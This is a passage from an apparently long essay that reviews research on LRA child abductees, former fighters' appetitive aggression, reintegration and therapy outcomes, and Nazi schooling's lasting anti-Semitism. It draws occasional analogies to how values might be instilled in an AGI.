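It is usually hard to tell how an armed group has changed its members, because violent people may be more likely to join. But LRA raiders took almost anyone they found at home, and the only criterion their leaders mentioned to Beber and Blattman was age. Whether they captured a boy therefore depended mostly on where and when he lived, and very little on his temperament or politics. The people the LRA took should resemble the people it missed, which makes the abductions a natural experiment.

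To test this, Beber and Blattman surveyed 1,360 young people from two northern districts, 688 of whom the LRA had abducted. They started from a 2002 list of households, asked who had lived in each one in 1996, and traced those who had moved. After they accounted for year and place of birth, abduction was not predicted by a family's wealth, education or occupation, or by the death of a parent. The same traits did predict who joined a government militia, so the survey could detect selection. Raiders struck large households slightly less often, perhaps because a small band found them hard to control.

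Capture was close to random, but survival and return were not. By the time of the survey, 29 percent of male captives and 12 percent of female captives had died or never returned. If loyal fighters died in battle, the survey would understate the LRA's influence, and if defiant captives died while escaping, it would overstate it. Nobody knows which effect was larger.

Beber and Blattman compared LRA captives of different ages, because people who never lived with the group can't say whether captivity made them loyal to it. Such a comparison would be misleading among volunteers, since a boy who joins a rebel army at twelve is probably unusual for his age. The LRA's near-random abduction largely removes that problem, but a boy of twelve still differs from a man of twenty-five in other ways, and the rebels may have treated them differently.

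### Why a commander might prefer children

Children take longer to train than adults and are usually worse at fighting, so Beber and Blattman built a mathematical model of why a commander would want them. In the model, the commander cannot see how hard a recruit tries, only whether a raid succeeds, and he sets rewards and punishments accordingly. The recruit decides how hard to try, and stays only if life in the group seems at least as good as what he expects outside. His effort has a cost to him:

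cost of effort = θⁿ × a²

Here *a* is effort, from 0 to 1, and θ is ability, which is 1 for an adult and lower for a less able child. *n* measures indoctrination. When *n* is 0, a given effort is equally burdensome for a child and an adult. As *n* rises, it becomes less burdensome for the child but not for the adult, because 1 to any power is 1.

Suppose a child is half as able as an adult, so θ is 0.5. The chance of success is ability times effort, so he must try twice as hard to do as well. Because the formula squares effort, this makes the burden on him four times as great if there is no indoctrination. If *n* is 2, indoctrination cuts that burden to a quarter, which exactly makes up the difference. If *n* is higher, he achieves more than the adult for the same rewards and punishments, until he is trying as hard as he can.

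A less able child can also be worth recruiting without any indoctrination if he expects less from leaving. He may have a poorer life to return to, less chance of escaping, or false beliefs about what awaits him. Beber and Blattman show that for less able children to be worth recruiting, they must be easier to indoctrinate, expect less from leaving, or both. Both conditions matter more when an armed group loses little by punishing its recruits. The LRA lost very little, because it had little popular support to begin with and its foreign backer, Sudan, was indifferent to human rights.

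Beber and Blattman's model uses a lower cost of effort to represent a child who has come to share the commander's goals. The same lower cost could equally represent a child who has only grown numb to killing. The model may therefore explain why armed groups recruit children without showing whether those children's values change.

### What former captives said about their loyalty

About 31 percent of former captives said they had once felt allegiance to the LRA or to Kony. The share was 63 percent among those who had spent more than two months with the rebels. Only 11 percent of all captives said they had ever wanted to stay, so at least 20 percent had felt allegiance without wanting to stay. Some of them may have been loyal mainly to their comrades, like the Libyan fighters who felt closer to their battalions than to their families.

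Neither figure for allegiance directly measures the effect of captivity. The 31 percent includes people who spent only a few hours or days with the rebels, which lowers the average. Beber and Blattman asked about some attitudes only when captivity had lasted more than two weeks, and counted everyone else as a "no". The 63 percent is skewed upward, because loyal captives had less reason to run away before the two months were up.

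The captives' experiences varied considerably with their age.

| | Age 11–13 at capture | Age 24–26 at capture |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in captivity | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Once felt allegiance | 34% | 22% |
| Received propaganda (males only) | 42% | 79% |
| Planned their escape | 49% | 61% |
| Knew where they were when they escaped | 38% | 49% |

"Propaganda" here means promises of wealth or rank after victory, or appeals to ethnic dominance. Younger captives received less of it and were more likely to face only threats, yet they were also more likely to become loyal. If political lessons had been the main source of loyalty, we would expect the opposite pattern. Perhaps the LRA argued with adults because threats were not enough to keep them, while children became loyal through fear, ritual and dependence on their captors.

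Younger captives may have felt more allegiance partly because they were held longer. Those aged 11 to 13 spent seven and a half months longer with the rebels than those in their mid-twenties, which gave them more time to grow attached. They stayed longer partly for practical reasons. Fewer of them knew where they were, and a man who had served Kony for seven years said that children found escape difficult because they did not know how to do it. Twelve-year-olds may have been somewhat easier to persuade, or they may just have been exposed for longer.

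The difference is also fairly small. Even among captives aged 11 to 13, about two-thirds did not report ever feeling allegiance, although some had not been there long. The wish to stay was most common among teenagers, at about 13 percent, and fell towards zero among young children and adults. Junior commanders described children under twelve as extremely loyal servants but poor fighters. If the commanders were right, these children were loyal even though few of them wanted to stay.

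Kony almost always chose his bodyguards from the youngest able-bodied boys, usually aged 13 or 14. This is useful evidence of the boys' loyalty because it does not depend on what captives later said about themselves, and Kony had good reason to judge his bodyguards' loyalty carefully. But he also suspected that adults might be government spies, which gave him a reason to prefer boys even if they were no more devoted.

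### Feigned loyalty and "awakening"

Captives had to look loyal whatever they felt. *A combination of combat experience, early abduction, and severe traumatization* (Zeller, Conrad and colleagues, 2020) quotes a former child soldier who said that commanders told children to sing and laugh after committing violence and "did not want to see anyone showing sadness". An observer in the camp could not have told which children were only pretending to be cheerful.

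Beber and Blattman's interviews are better evidence because the former captives were out of Kony's reach. But someone who has returned to a village that the LRA raided has good reason to deny ever having been loyal to it, so the true share may be higher than 31 percent. Beber and Blattman point out that this would not distort their comparison between ages if everyone hid the truth equally often. However, neighbours may forgive a boy of twelve more readily than a man of twenty-five, which would give the men more reason to hide their loyalty. If they did hide it more often, the real difference between the ages was smaller than the survey suggests.

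Pretence can also become sincere. A man who had spent two years in captivity said he began by acting like the others to survive, but for a time "I forgot the survival and became a part of them". Many others described a similar forgetting, and some said the holy oil had made them forget home. These accounts may be accurate, but blaming the oil also gives them an excuse for what they did in captivity.

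Long-term captives often decided to escape after what Beber and Blattman call an "awakening". One young man said that as he grew up, "I saw that everything Kony said was false". He reasoned that if Kony had been right, the government would have fallen by then. Another noticed that the leaders kept the goods he had helped to steal. This loyalty rested largely on a belief about what would happen, and it ended when the captives stopped believing it. They may have wanted much the same things throughout, such as safety and a share of the wealth, and changed their minds only about how to get them.

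A third man's account is less clear. He had been confident of victory, then saw the rebels killing civilians, looting and fighting without success, and decided they were wasting their time. His mention of the killings suggests he had kept or recovered some of his earlier moral values, but he might have stayed if the rebels had been winning.

The rebels' response to radio broadcasts also suggests that false beliefs kept many captives from leaving. Ugandan organisations began broadcasting messages of welcome and amnesty in 2000. According to one rebel commander, by 2004 the broadcasts had led to orders to stop abducting people, because new captives would tell the others the truth and cause mass desertion. Such orders suggest that the leaders doubted their fighters' devotion.

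All these accounts come from people who left, so they leave out captives who died loyal. Those who escaped may also have remembered a gradual change of heart as a single moment. Still, the accounts suggest that loyalty built on lies can disappear quickly. Anyone who used false claims to make an AGI loyal would face the same risk, probably sooner, because a capable AGI would be better than a captive child at checking those claims.

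### A taste for violence

A person who feels no loyalty to an armed group can still come to enjoy fighting. Psychologists at the University of Konstanz in Germany study appetitive aggression, which means finding it exciting or rewarding to harm others. They measure it with fifteen questions, such as "Is it exciting for you if you make an opponent really suffer?", each scored from 0 to 4 for a maximum total of 60. Someone with a high score wants violence partly for its own sake, which is a value and not just obedience. This value is different from belief in a cause, since a devoted rebel could hate killing.

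Hermenau, Hecker and colleagues interviewed 200 former fighters in eastern Congo for *Growing up in armed groups* (2013). On a measure of how exciting they found violence, the 126 who had joined before they were 18 scored 27 on average, and the 74 who had joined as adults scored 20. The former child soldiers had also committed more kinds of violence. They had not served longer, so length of service cannot explain their higher scores. But they were about 21 years old when interviewed, while the others were about 31, and younger men may find violence more exciting.

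For *Becoming cruel*, Weierstall, Haer and colleagues (2013) interviewed 95 former members of Congolese armed groups and also linked early recruitment to higher scores. They suggest that children normally learn to restrain an appetite for violence in civilian life, and that early recruitment interrupts this learning. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether armed groups make children cruel or only fail to teach them restraint. If the groups had made them cruel, longer membership or more military training might have raised the scores, but neither had a detectable effect, although the number of combat actions a person had taken part in did.

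Weierstall and colleagues also write that, among people of the same age, those who joined earlier scored higher. But the coefficients they print have the opposite signs, which would mean that those who joined later scored higher. Either the text or the numbers must be wrong, so the study is weak evidence about early recruitment.

Köbach and Elbert (2015), in *Sensitive periods for developing a robust trait of appetitive aggression*, examined the ages at which belonging to an armed group best predicted appetitive aggression. They interviewed a different group of 95 Congolese fighters, who were leaving armed groups in 2013, and recorded whether each had been a member at each age from 6 to 25. They then used a program that builds many decision trees to rank each piece of information by how much it helped predict a fighter's aggression score. Membership at 16 had an importance of 2.75 and membership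 at 17 had 2.24, while no age from 6 to 14 exceeded 0.2. The number of kinds of violence a fighter had committed had an importance of 66.46, far more than any age.

Zeller and colleagues studied 1,166 people in northern Uganda whom the LRA had abducted, about half of them women. Their typical score was only 11. People abducted at a younger age scored higher, but only if they had also experienced or witnessed many kinds of traumatic event. The coefficients imply that at 29 kinds, which was typical of this group, being abducted ten years younger was associated with a score about 3.5 points higher. The difference grows to about 7.6 points at 40 kinds. It reverses below about 20 kinds, and at 15 kinds people abducted younger scored slightly lower. Men's and women's scores did not differ significantly, and people who had fought in combat scored only about 2.3 points higher.

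### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because the researchers controlled for different things. If early recruitment gives a boy more time to commit violence, and committing violence gives him a taste for it, then early recruitment matters only because of what he goes on to do. Köbach and Elbert controlled for the violence each fighter had committed, so in that case they would find little separate effect of age. Zeller and colleagues did not control for it, so their estimate for early abduction would include any effect that worked through violence.

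The samples also differed. In Congo, the researchers mostly interviewed fighters, many of whom had volunteered. In Uganda, the LRA had abducted everyone in the sample, and more than half had never fought. People who choose to join an armed group and stay to fight are probably more likely than abductees to have liked violence from the start.

Köbach and Elbert's finding that ages 6 to 14 hardly matter may also have a statistical cause. Half of the fighters in their sample first joined at 17 or later, so relatively few could have been in an armed group as young children. Even if early membership mattered a great deal to those few, it might do little to improve predictions for the whole sample. Also, a boy who joined at nine and was still there at sixteen counted as a member at both ages, so some of the importance of membership at sixteen may come from boys who joined much earlier.

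The more serious difficulty is that these researchers interviewed each person only once. They found that people who committed more kinds of violence enjoyed violence more, but they can't tell which came first. Committing violence may lead people to enjoy it, as the Konstanz psychologists argue. People who already enjoyed violence may also have committed more of it, or commanders may have given them more chances to. *Aggression inoculates against PTSD symptom severity* (Hecker, Hermenau and colleagues, 2013) reports that both volunteering and joining as a child were linked to higher scores for enjoyment of violence among Congolese fighters. Volunteering had a standardised weight of 0.20 and joining as a child 0.14, while violence committed had a stronger link than either, at 0.40. The link with volunteering is what one would expect if some recruits enjoyed violence before they joined.

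A larger study suggests that being treated cruelly in childhood is not enough to produce this taste for violence. For *Predictors of posttraumatic stress and appetitive aggression*, Nandi, Crombach and colleagues (2015) interviewed 948 soldiers and former fighters in Burundi. Childhood maltreatment alone was not associated with higher appetitive aggression scores, but maltreatment combined with having committed violence was. On this evidence, a harsh upbringing may matter mainly because it changes how people respond to the violence they later commit.

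The link between committing violence and enjoying it also seems to last. In *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*, Köbach, Nandi and colleagues (2015) studied 367 former fighters in Burundi who had left their armed groups an average of five and a half years earlier. The number of kinds of violence they had committed was still the best predictor of their appetitive aggression scores. Their commanders no longer controlled them, so obedience is an unlikely explanation. But this doesn't show that fighting gave them a taste for violence, since a taste they had before joining could last just as long.

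Interviewing people before and after they are exposed to violence would help. Nandi, Crombach and colleagues (2020), in *The cycle of violence as a function of PTSD and appetitive aggression*, did this with Burundian soldiers, 468 of whom spent a year in Somalia between the two interviews. But they were already soldiers, and researchers can't arrange to interview children just before rebels abduct them. It would be more practical to separate violence that commanders forced captives to commit from violence that fighters chose. An existing taste for violence can explain why a boy volunteers to kill, but not why a commander arbitrarily picks him and forces him to. If boys picked this way later enjoyed violence more than other captives did, that would be good evidence that being forced to commit violence can change what a child wants.

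## What child soldiers were like after they left

Most of the LRA's captives eventually went home, where Kony could no longer reward or punish them. If captivity had made them violent, it should have shown in how they treated their families and neighbours. Blattman and Annan (2010), in *The Consequences of Child Soldiering*, tested this with 741 young men from northern Uganda, 462 of whom the LRA had abducted. They were the male half of the survey that Beber and Blattman also used. Because capture was close to random, the men who were not abducted make a fair comparison group.

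The LRA had forced about two-thirds of the captives to commit a crime or an act of violence. Yet only 7 percent of the former captives reported hostile behaviour such as quarrelling, threatening people or using abusive language, the same share as among men the LRA had never taken. In both groups, 7 percent had been in a physical fight in the past six months.

Blattman and Annan then compared men born in the same year and place, and adjusted for their families' circumstances before the abductions.

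| Outcome | Men never abducted | Estimated effect of abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile behaviour | 7% | 3 points higher |
| Physical fight in past six months | 7% | 2 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Years of education | 7.6 | 0.75 lower |
| Able to read a book or newspaper | 80% | 15 points lower |
| Skilled work or own small business | 12% | 5 points lower |
| Daily earnings | – | about a third lower |
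| Score for psychological distress | 3.8 | 0.57 higher |

Only the first row suggests that captivity made the men more aggressive. The difference is three percentage points, or about fourteen of the 462 captives, and Blattman and Annan call it fragile because it disappears in almost any other version of the analysis. The estimate for fights has a margin of error of about four points either way, so captivity is unlikely to have raised the share of men who fought by more than about two points.

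An earlier Ugandan study found abducted children more hostile and less helpful than others. But its researchers interviewed whichever children were easy to reach and did not discuss how that might have affected the results. The children aid workers already know are often the ones in most trouble, so a sample like this can make captivity look more damaging than it was.

The clearest harm was to the men's schooling and earnings. They lost almost exactly as much schooling as the time they had spent in captivity, and Blattman and Annan estimate that this accounts for about half of the fall in earnings. Former captives were also more distressed, especially those who had seen or done the most violence. Each kind of violent act a man had committed was associated with a bigger rise in distress than each kind he had suffered or witnessed. One young man whom the rebels had forced to kill his brother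 began to dream of him a week later, and sometimes saw him during the day. Such distress would be surprising in people who had become indifferent to killing, though some of it may have been fear of revenge or of spirits rather than remorse.

The former captives also took a larger part in public life than other men. They were 28 percent more likely to have voted in a 2005 referendum and about twice as likely to be community organisers. Community organisers are elected, and neighbours would presumably not have voted for a man they thought dangerous.

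### What the comparison leaves out

The survey relied on the men's own accounts of their behaviour, and a former rebel has good reason to say that he doesn't threaten people. Before the survey, researchers interviewed forty young people in depth, along with their families, friends, teachers and colleagues, and these interviews also suggested that aggression was low. But a man who lives peacefully in a village may still believe in Kony's cause. He may also be keeping his temper because his neighbours are watching, much as he once obeyed because his commander was watching. Low rates of fighting are therefore evidence against the idea that captivity made most men uncontrollably violent, but weaker evidence of what they would do if another armed group offered them power.

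The average captive was fifteen when the LRA took him and stayed for about nine months. Afterwards he could go back to the language, religion and often the family he had grown up with. The survey is good evidence that a short, brutal interruption need not destroy an earlier upbringing, but it is not evidence about a child, or an AGI, with no earlier upbringing to return to.

Blattman and Annan found no link between a man's hostility and how long the rebels had held him, how much violence he had committed or how old he was when they took him. Some of the men had spent years with the rebels, so this partly answers the objection that nine months was too short. But the length of captivity was not random, and the captives who stayed longest were the least likely to be at home for an interview.

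The missing men are a bigger problem. Beber and Blattman reported that 29 percent of male captives had died or never returned. Of every hundred, then, about 71 came home, and five of those (7 percent) reported hostile behaviour. If a third of the missing 29 had also become hostile, the rate for all hundred would be about 15 percent, twice what the survey found. If hardly any had, it would be below 7 percent.

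Blattman and Annan tried to allow for this by dropping the most or least hostile men from the comparison group, which barely changed the results. However, this method corrects only for a difference in how many men were missing, and the shares missing from the two groups were nearly equal (30 percent of captives and 28 percent of the others). Most of the missing captives were probably dead, while many of the other missing men had moved away, and adjusting for numbers can't show what the dead would have been like.

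The comparison group had also lived through the war. Most people in the region had fled to displacement camps, and many had seen rebels kill or mutilate someone they knew. If the war made everyone more aggressive, comparing former captives with their neighbours would not show it. The survey measures what captivity added to an already violent childhood. Most armed groups that recruit children operate in places where children already grow up around violence.

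Even if all the figures are right, they have two possible explanations. Captivity may never have changed what the men wanted, or it may have done so only for the change to fade once they were home. Harris and Byrnes would expect it to fade. Nobody measured the men's hostility on the day they escaped, so the survey can't show which explanation is right. But nearly a third of former captives told Beber and Blattman that they had once felt allegiance to the rebels, and most of them must have lost it at some point, so fading is at least part of the explanation.

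### Experiments with money

A behavioural experiment can reveal more about people's values than a question about quarrels, because people have to give something up. In a trust game, one player may send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to give back. The second player would profit most by keeping everything, so the amount they return measures their trustworthiness.

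*Trusting Former Rebels* (Michal Bauer, Nathan Fiala and Ian Levely, *Economic Journal*, 2018) reports such experiments with former LRA captives. Men who had been soldiers for longer were more trustworthy, and the effect was strongest among those who had been soldiers at an early age. Parents of former soldiers seemed to know this, since they trusted former soldiers more and expected them to give more back.

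This finding is almost the reverse of what people who call child soldiers a lost generation would predict. The difference grew with time spent in the group, which is evidence against the view that captivity had no effect on values. One explanation is that life in a rebel unit depends on cooperation, and boys who learned to share food and risk with comrades kept the habit. Another is that returned soldiers were especially keen to show that they deserved a place at home, in which case the effect would come from the return and not from captivity.

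But boys who felt bound to the people around them may have stayed longer, and would also be likely to return money in a game years later. If so, Bauer and colleagues measured a trait the boys had before they became soldiers.

A person can also be trustworthy without being kind to everyone. The LRA's commanders needed fighters who were loyal to one another while they attacked villages, and a man could learn this loyalty without learning to care about strangers. Still, the experiment shows that cruel treatment does not necessarily make people cheat their neighbours.

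### Longer captivity in Sierra Leone and Mozambique

Children in Sierra Leone's civil war (1991–2002) were often younger than the Ugandan captives and spent much longer with armed groups. Theresa Betancourt, a professor of social work, began following some of them when the war ended. According to Boston College, where she works, her study has recruited 529. Most had served the Revolutionary United Front, a rebel force that made them join at an average age of just under eleven. *The intergenerational impact of war on mental health and psychosocial wellbeing* (Betancourt, Keegan and colleagues, 2020) reports that they stayed for 3.3 years on average, and that a quarter said they had killed or injured someone.

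Former child soldiers who had killed or injured others later showed less prosocial behaviour, meaning they were less helpful and considerate. This is better evidence of a change in values than anything in the Ugandan survey. But, as in the research on appetitive aggression, nobody can tell whether the violence changed them or they were already less prosocial. Betancourt's analyses mostly compare former child soldiers with one another, so they can't show how the same children would have turned out if the rebels had not taken them.

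In 2016 and 2017, when the former child soldiers were adults, 47 percent had symptoms of anxiety or depression above the study's threshold, and 28 percent probably had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). These are high rates so long after the war, though Sierra Leone had also just been through an Ebola epidemic. But a person can suffer from such symptoms for decades without wishing anyone harm. In *Shadows into Light* (2025), her book about the study, Betancourt rejects the idea that these children were a lost generation and describes healing and growing acceptance as the main trend.

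One boy in the book came close to being raised by rebels. Science News' *How child soldiers heal after the trauma of war* describes Sahr, whom fighters kidnapped as a toddler and kept for four years. He came back with a quick temper, and people around him teased and shunned him, taking his temper as proof that the war had permanently damaged him. The temper could have come from the camp, from his treatment at home or from his genes, and one case is not enough to tell which, so his story doesn't supply the missing evidence about children with no earlier upbringing.

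The outcomes were more encouraging for the boys Neil Boothby followed in Mozambique. They had spent between two months and three years with Renamo, a rebel movement that also recruited by abduction. *Legacies of humanitarian neglect* (Parker, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) summarises what happened to 39 of them sixteen years after they returned. All were still deeply affected by the war, but most felt that their families and neighbours cared for them and respected them. As a group, they were doing as well as or better than people from similar backgrounds who had never been child soldiers.

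How long a boy was held seems to have mattered at first. In their 2006 account of the study, Boothby, Jennifer Crawford and Jason Halperin wrote that most boys who had spent six months or less with Renamo still trusted people and held their earlier values when they arrived at a rehabilitation centre. Boys who had stayed a year or more were more likely to see themselves as members of Renamo. This fits the Ugandan finding that allegiance was more common after longer captivity. Yet most of the boys in both groups later lived fairly ordinary lives, so even a boy who has taken on his captors' identity may eventually give it up.

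These boys had unusually good help. They spent six months at the centre before going home, and aid workers then followed them for two years. They could take up apprenticeships or get seeds and tools, while their communities held traditional healing ceremonies and rebuilt hospitals that served every child. Boothby did not choose the 39 at random, and nobody can say which part of the help worked, or whether the boys would have recovered without it.

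A larger study in Burundi had a similar result. Parker and colleagues report that 452 former child soldiers who had joined an economic programme were living much like 191 participants who had never been soldiers. But some of the 452 may not have been soldiers either, because people identified themselves and may have thought that claiming to be a former child soldier would get them a place in the programme.

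### What acceptance changed

Researchers disagree about how Ugandan communities received the people who came back. Blattman and Annan write that fewer than 2 percent of returned captives reported insults or fear from their family and community. Parker and colleagues found that 59 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women they interviewed had experienced stigma. One woman's neighbours asked her new partner why he was keeping someone who might wake up one day and kill him.

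Some of the gap comes from how and when the researchers asked. Blattman and Annan surveyed people in 2005 and 2006, when many returns were recent, while Parker and colleagues interviewed people between 2013 and 2016. Parker's team traced people through a reception centre's records, asked directly about finger-pointing, and counted any such experience since the person's return. An initial welcome could also have faded, and many people told Parker's team that it had. Another study from northern Uganda, *Stigmatization Is Associated With Increased PTSD Risk After Traumatic Stress*, also found that many former captives faced strong stigma. The low figure probably understates what former captives experienced over their lives as a whole.

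In Parker and colleagues' sample, people who had spent less time with the LRA were more likely to report stigma. This is probably because they more often went back to family land, where relatives knew their history and feared that they carried *cen*, a harmful spiritual force from violence and contact with the dead. Those who had been away longest tended to settle in towns. Stigma therefore depended partly on where a person lived, and it was a poor guide to how much the LRA had changed them.

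For *Stigma and Acceptance of Sierra Leone's Child Soldiers*, Betancourt, Thomson and colleagues interviewed 323 former child soldiers as adults and sorted them by how stigma and acceptance had changed since the war. One group had been accepted throughout, another had little acceptance at first but gained it, and a third faced continued stigma and rejection. Members of the third group were around three times more likely to attempt suicide.

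The former child soldiers who gained acceptance had seen about as much violence as those who faced continued rejection, according to a summary by NICHD, the US government's institute for child health research. But as adults they did nearly as well as those who had been accepted all along, apart from slightly more trouble with the police. If violence alone had decided how they turned out, they should have resembled the rejected group.

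This does not prove that acceptance caused the recovery. Families may more readily accept a child who is already calming down, and give up on one who keeps losing his temper, as people gave up on Sahr. Isatu, whom rebels captured when she was twelve, came home to support from her family and community, worked hard, and attracted more support. She is now a doctor. In both cases the child's behaviour and other people's reactions seem to have reinforced each other. A study that only observes people can't fully separate the two effects, and it would be unethical to run an experiment that randomly assigned families to reject their children.

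If acceptance matters as much as Betancourt believes, the people who receive a former child soldier are in effect helping to raise them, and can have as much influence as the commander did. This supports Byrnes's view that people keep learning from whatever surrounds them. It also helps explain why researchers who study returned child soldiers can't give a single answer about how much harm armed groups do, since the answer varies with what the children come home to.

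Some of the harm may reach the next generation. Betancourt has found that former child soldiers who struggle to control their emotions tend to use less positive parenting, and that their children have more behaviour problems. The parents' genes and poverty could each explain part of this. Her team is now studying the children.

### Dominic Ongwen

Surveys of people who went home leave out those who stayed and rose through the ranks. The best known is Dominic Ongwen, whom the LRA abducted in 1987 when he was about nine. He became a brigade commander and remained with the group until 2015. In February 2021 the International Criminal Court convicted him of 61 war crimes and crimes against humanity committed in his mid-twenties. They included murder, torture, sexual slavery and recruiting children under fifteen as soldiers, as the LRA had recruited him.

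Ongwen's lawyers argued that his years in the LRA had left him mentally ill, and that he had acted under threat of death. The judges rejected both defences. They found no evidence of a mental disorder that would have removed his responsibility, and noted that other commanders had escaped, that he had sometimes disregarded Kony's orders, and that he kept being promoted. In their view, despite what had happened to him as a boy, he was by then a powerful man making his own decisions.

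The judges gave his childhood more weight when they sentenced him in May 2021. They considered life imprisonment but gave him 25 years, largely because of his abduction and his early years with the LRA. One of the three would have given him 30. The judges probably thought his upbringing had influenced what he became but had not wholly determined his conduct, since they convicted him but reduced his sentence. The appeal judges upheld both the conviction and the sentence in December 2022.

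The court was deciding how much to blame Ongwen, not what made him violent, but its findings bear on whether he acted from values or obedience. If the judges were right that fear did not explain his crimes, then a boy taken at nine had become a man who carried out atrocities willingly. That would make him a much clearer example for the argument about indoctrinated children than a captive who once felt allegiance and then escaped.

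Ongwen's case is weak evidence about how often abducted children become committed commanders. The LRA abducted tens of thousands of people, and very few rose to senior command. Kony probably promoted boys who took to the work, and most of the others were lost in battle or escaped. One case can't show whether Ongwen was among the few children with the temperament for command or whether he stayed with the rebels long enough, twenty-seven years, for that life to shape him.

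### Whether treatment can reverse the damage

Therapists have run several controlled trials with young people from these wars, mostly to relieve distress. One of the best, published by Verena Ertl and colleagues in 2011, involved 85 former child soldiers in northern Uganda who had PTSD. Local people without medical training gave one group eight sessions of narrative exposure therapy, in which a person tells their life story in order and describes each traumatic event in detail. A second group received extra schooling with some counselling, and a third went on a waiting list.

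Over the next year, symptoms fell by about 14 points more in the therapy group than in the schooling group, on a scale that runs to well over 100. The 95 percent confidence interval was about 1 to 27 points. The advantage over the waiting list was similar, at 13 points, but narrowly missed statistical significance. The therapy probably works, but the true benefit could be very small or very large.

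Other trials had mixed results. *Group psychosocial interventions for anxiety, depression, and post-traumatic stress disorder*, a review of randomized trials, describes one with 314 depressed teenagers in Ugandan displacement camps. Group therapy helped the girls a great deal but had no clear effect on the boys. The benefit did not differ significantly between teenagers the LRA had abducted and those it had not. This is mildly encouraging, since lasting damage from captivity might have made former captives harder to treat.

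*Improving outcomes for caregivers through treatment of young people affected by war* (McBain, Salhi and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of a course for 436 war-affected people aged 15 to 24 who had symptoms of depression and anxiety along with conduct problems. The participants were not specifically former fighters. The course did not significantly reduce PTSD compared with ordinary care, but Betancourt and colleagues, who developed it, say it helped participants manage their emotions and get on with other people.

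None of this shows that therapy can change a former fighter's values, since his nightmares can stop while his hatreds remain. In principle, relieving his distress over killing could even make killing easier for him, though there is no sign that this happened in Uganda.

An experiment in Liberia comes closer, because it measured crime and violence. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan recruited 999 men in the capital, Monrovia, who were living partly by theft, drug-selling and violence. More than a third had fought in Liberia's civil wars. The researchers randomly offered each man eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapists taught the men to control their anger and plan ahead, and encouraged them to think of themselves as ordinary members of society. The men practised this by dressing differently and visiting shops and banks where they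 had expected people to turn them away.

Therapy alone and cash alone each reduced crime and violence at first, but the effects faded within a year. The reduction lasted among men who received both, and ten years later their thefts, robberies and drug-selling were down by about half compared with men who had received neither. The researchers suspect that the money gave the men time to practise their new way of life before poverty pushed them back into crime.

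The Liberian men were adults with years of violence behind them, and eight weeks of teaching changed the way many of them lived. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a violent youth fixes a person's character permanently. But the men had volunteered for the programme, and many already wanted to be respectable, which the therapists built on. A fighter who was proud of his violence might have refused to take part.

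## Whether regimes can teach hatred to a generation

The men who took part in the Liberian therapy had chosen to, and the LRA held most of its captives for months rather than years. But a government can teach nearly every child in a country for a decade. Nazi Germany is the best-known case, because its schools taught hatred of Jews in every subject. It is also unusually easy to study, because researchers could question former pupils half a century later, when no teacher or youth leader had power over them.

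### What the pupils believed in old age

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (2015), the economists Voigtländer and Voth used two rounds of a national social survey, from 1996 and 2006. Their sample covered 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities, all with German parents and grandparents. Respondents answered seven questions about Jews on a scale from 1 to 7. Four were about equal rights for Jews, shame over German crimes, having a Jewish neighbour and having a Jew marry into the family. The other three were about whether Jews had too much influence in the world, were partly to blame for their own persecution, and exploited their status as victims.

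Voigtländer and Voth counted someone as a committed anti-Semite only if they scored 6 or 7 on all three of these last questions. About 4 percent of Germans did. They also averaged all seven answers to measure milder prejudice.

People born in the 1930s stood out on both measures. The table gives the differences after adjusting for sex, education, town size and other factors.

| Group | Compared with | Extra share of committed anti-Semites | Difference in average score |
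|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39 | Everyone else | 5.8 points | 0.35 |
| Born 1930–39 | Others born before 1950 | 3.9 points | 0.20 |
| Born 1920–39 | Everyone else | 4.4 points | 0.37 |

Comparing Hitler's pupils with Germans born after 1950 mixes the effect of Nazi teaching with the effect of growing up in a country where anti-Semitism was taboo. This is why the difference is smaller in the middle row. Its 3.9 points is therefore probably a better guide to what the Nazis achieved than 5.8, the figure people usually quote.

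### One in ten, or nine in ten

Outside the 1930s group, 3.6 percent of people were committed anti-Semites. Adding 5.8 points gives 9.4 percent for people born in the 1930s, about 2.6 times the rate among others. If the Nazi regime caused the whole difference, it was responsible for about 58 of every 94 committed anti-Semites born in that decade.

But 906 of the thousand would not be committed anti-Semites. Without the regime, about 964 would not have been, and the regime turned 58 of those, or roughly one in seventeen, into lasting fanatics. That is a small share for a government that controlled every school, newspaper and youth club.

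The other nine in ten did not necessarily reject what they had learned. The definition leaves out anyone who gave two extreme answers and one moderate one. Across the whole sample, 46 percent scored at least 5 on the question about Jews exploiting their status as victims, and more than a fifth scored at least 5 against equal rights. Some people may also have held such views strongly in 1945 and given them up in the fifty years before anyone asked these questions.

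The average score suggests a small effect on many people. A difference of 0.35 is about 0.3 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in a single person. But a small shift in the average can considerably increase the share of people with extreme views. If opinions followed a bell curve and everyone moved by 0.3 standard deviations, the share beyond a cut-off that initially included 3.6 percent of people would rise to about 6.7 percent. The actual share was even higher, which suggests that some children moved much further than others, though the comparison is rough because the two measures use different questions.

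If an AGI had a one-in-seventeen chance of becoming a fanatic and its developer then made a million copies of it, there would be a one-in-seventeen chance that all the copies were fanatics, rather than one fanatic in every seventeen copies.

### Where the lessons worked best

Parties whose main aim was to act against Jews stood in German elections from the 1890s, long before the Nazi party existed. They never did well nationally, but they won more than 40 percent of the vote in some districts. Voigtländer and Voth averaged their results over the six elections from 1890 to 1912 and compared them with the modern survey. Around 2000, nearly 8 percent of people were committed anti-Semites in the third of places where these parties had done best, compared with a little over 2 percent in the third where they had done worst.

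Nazi teaching also had more effect in these places. According to the paper's estimates, being born in the 1930s raised the chance of being a committed anti-Semite by 4.3 percentage points in towns where the anti-Semitic parties had won no votes, by about 8 points where they had averaged 10 percent of the vote, and by about 12 points where they had averaged 20 percent.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept claims more readily when they fit what one already believes. But a six-year-old has few beliefs to confirm, so the beliefs of the adults nearby may have mattered more. A child in such a town would have heard the same thing from his teacher, his grandfather and the baker. Alfons Heck, who rose high in the Hitler Youth, later wrote that children like him had no chance unless their parents were brave enough to pass on their opposition, and that few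 were.

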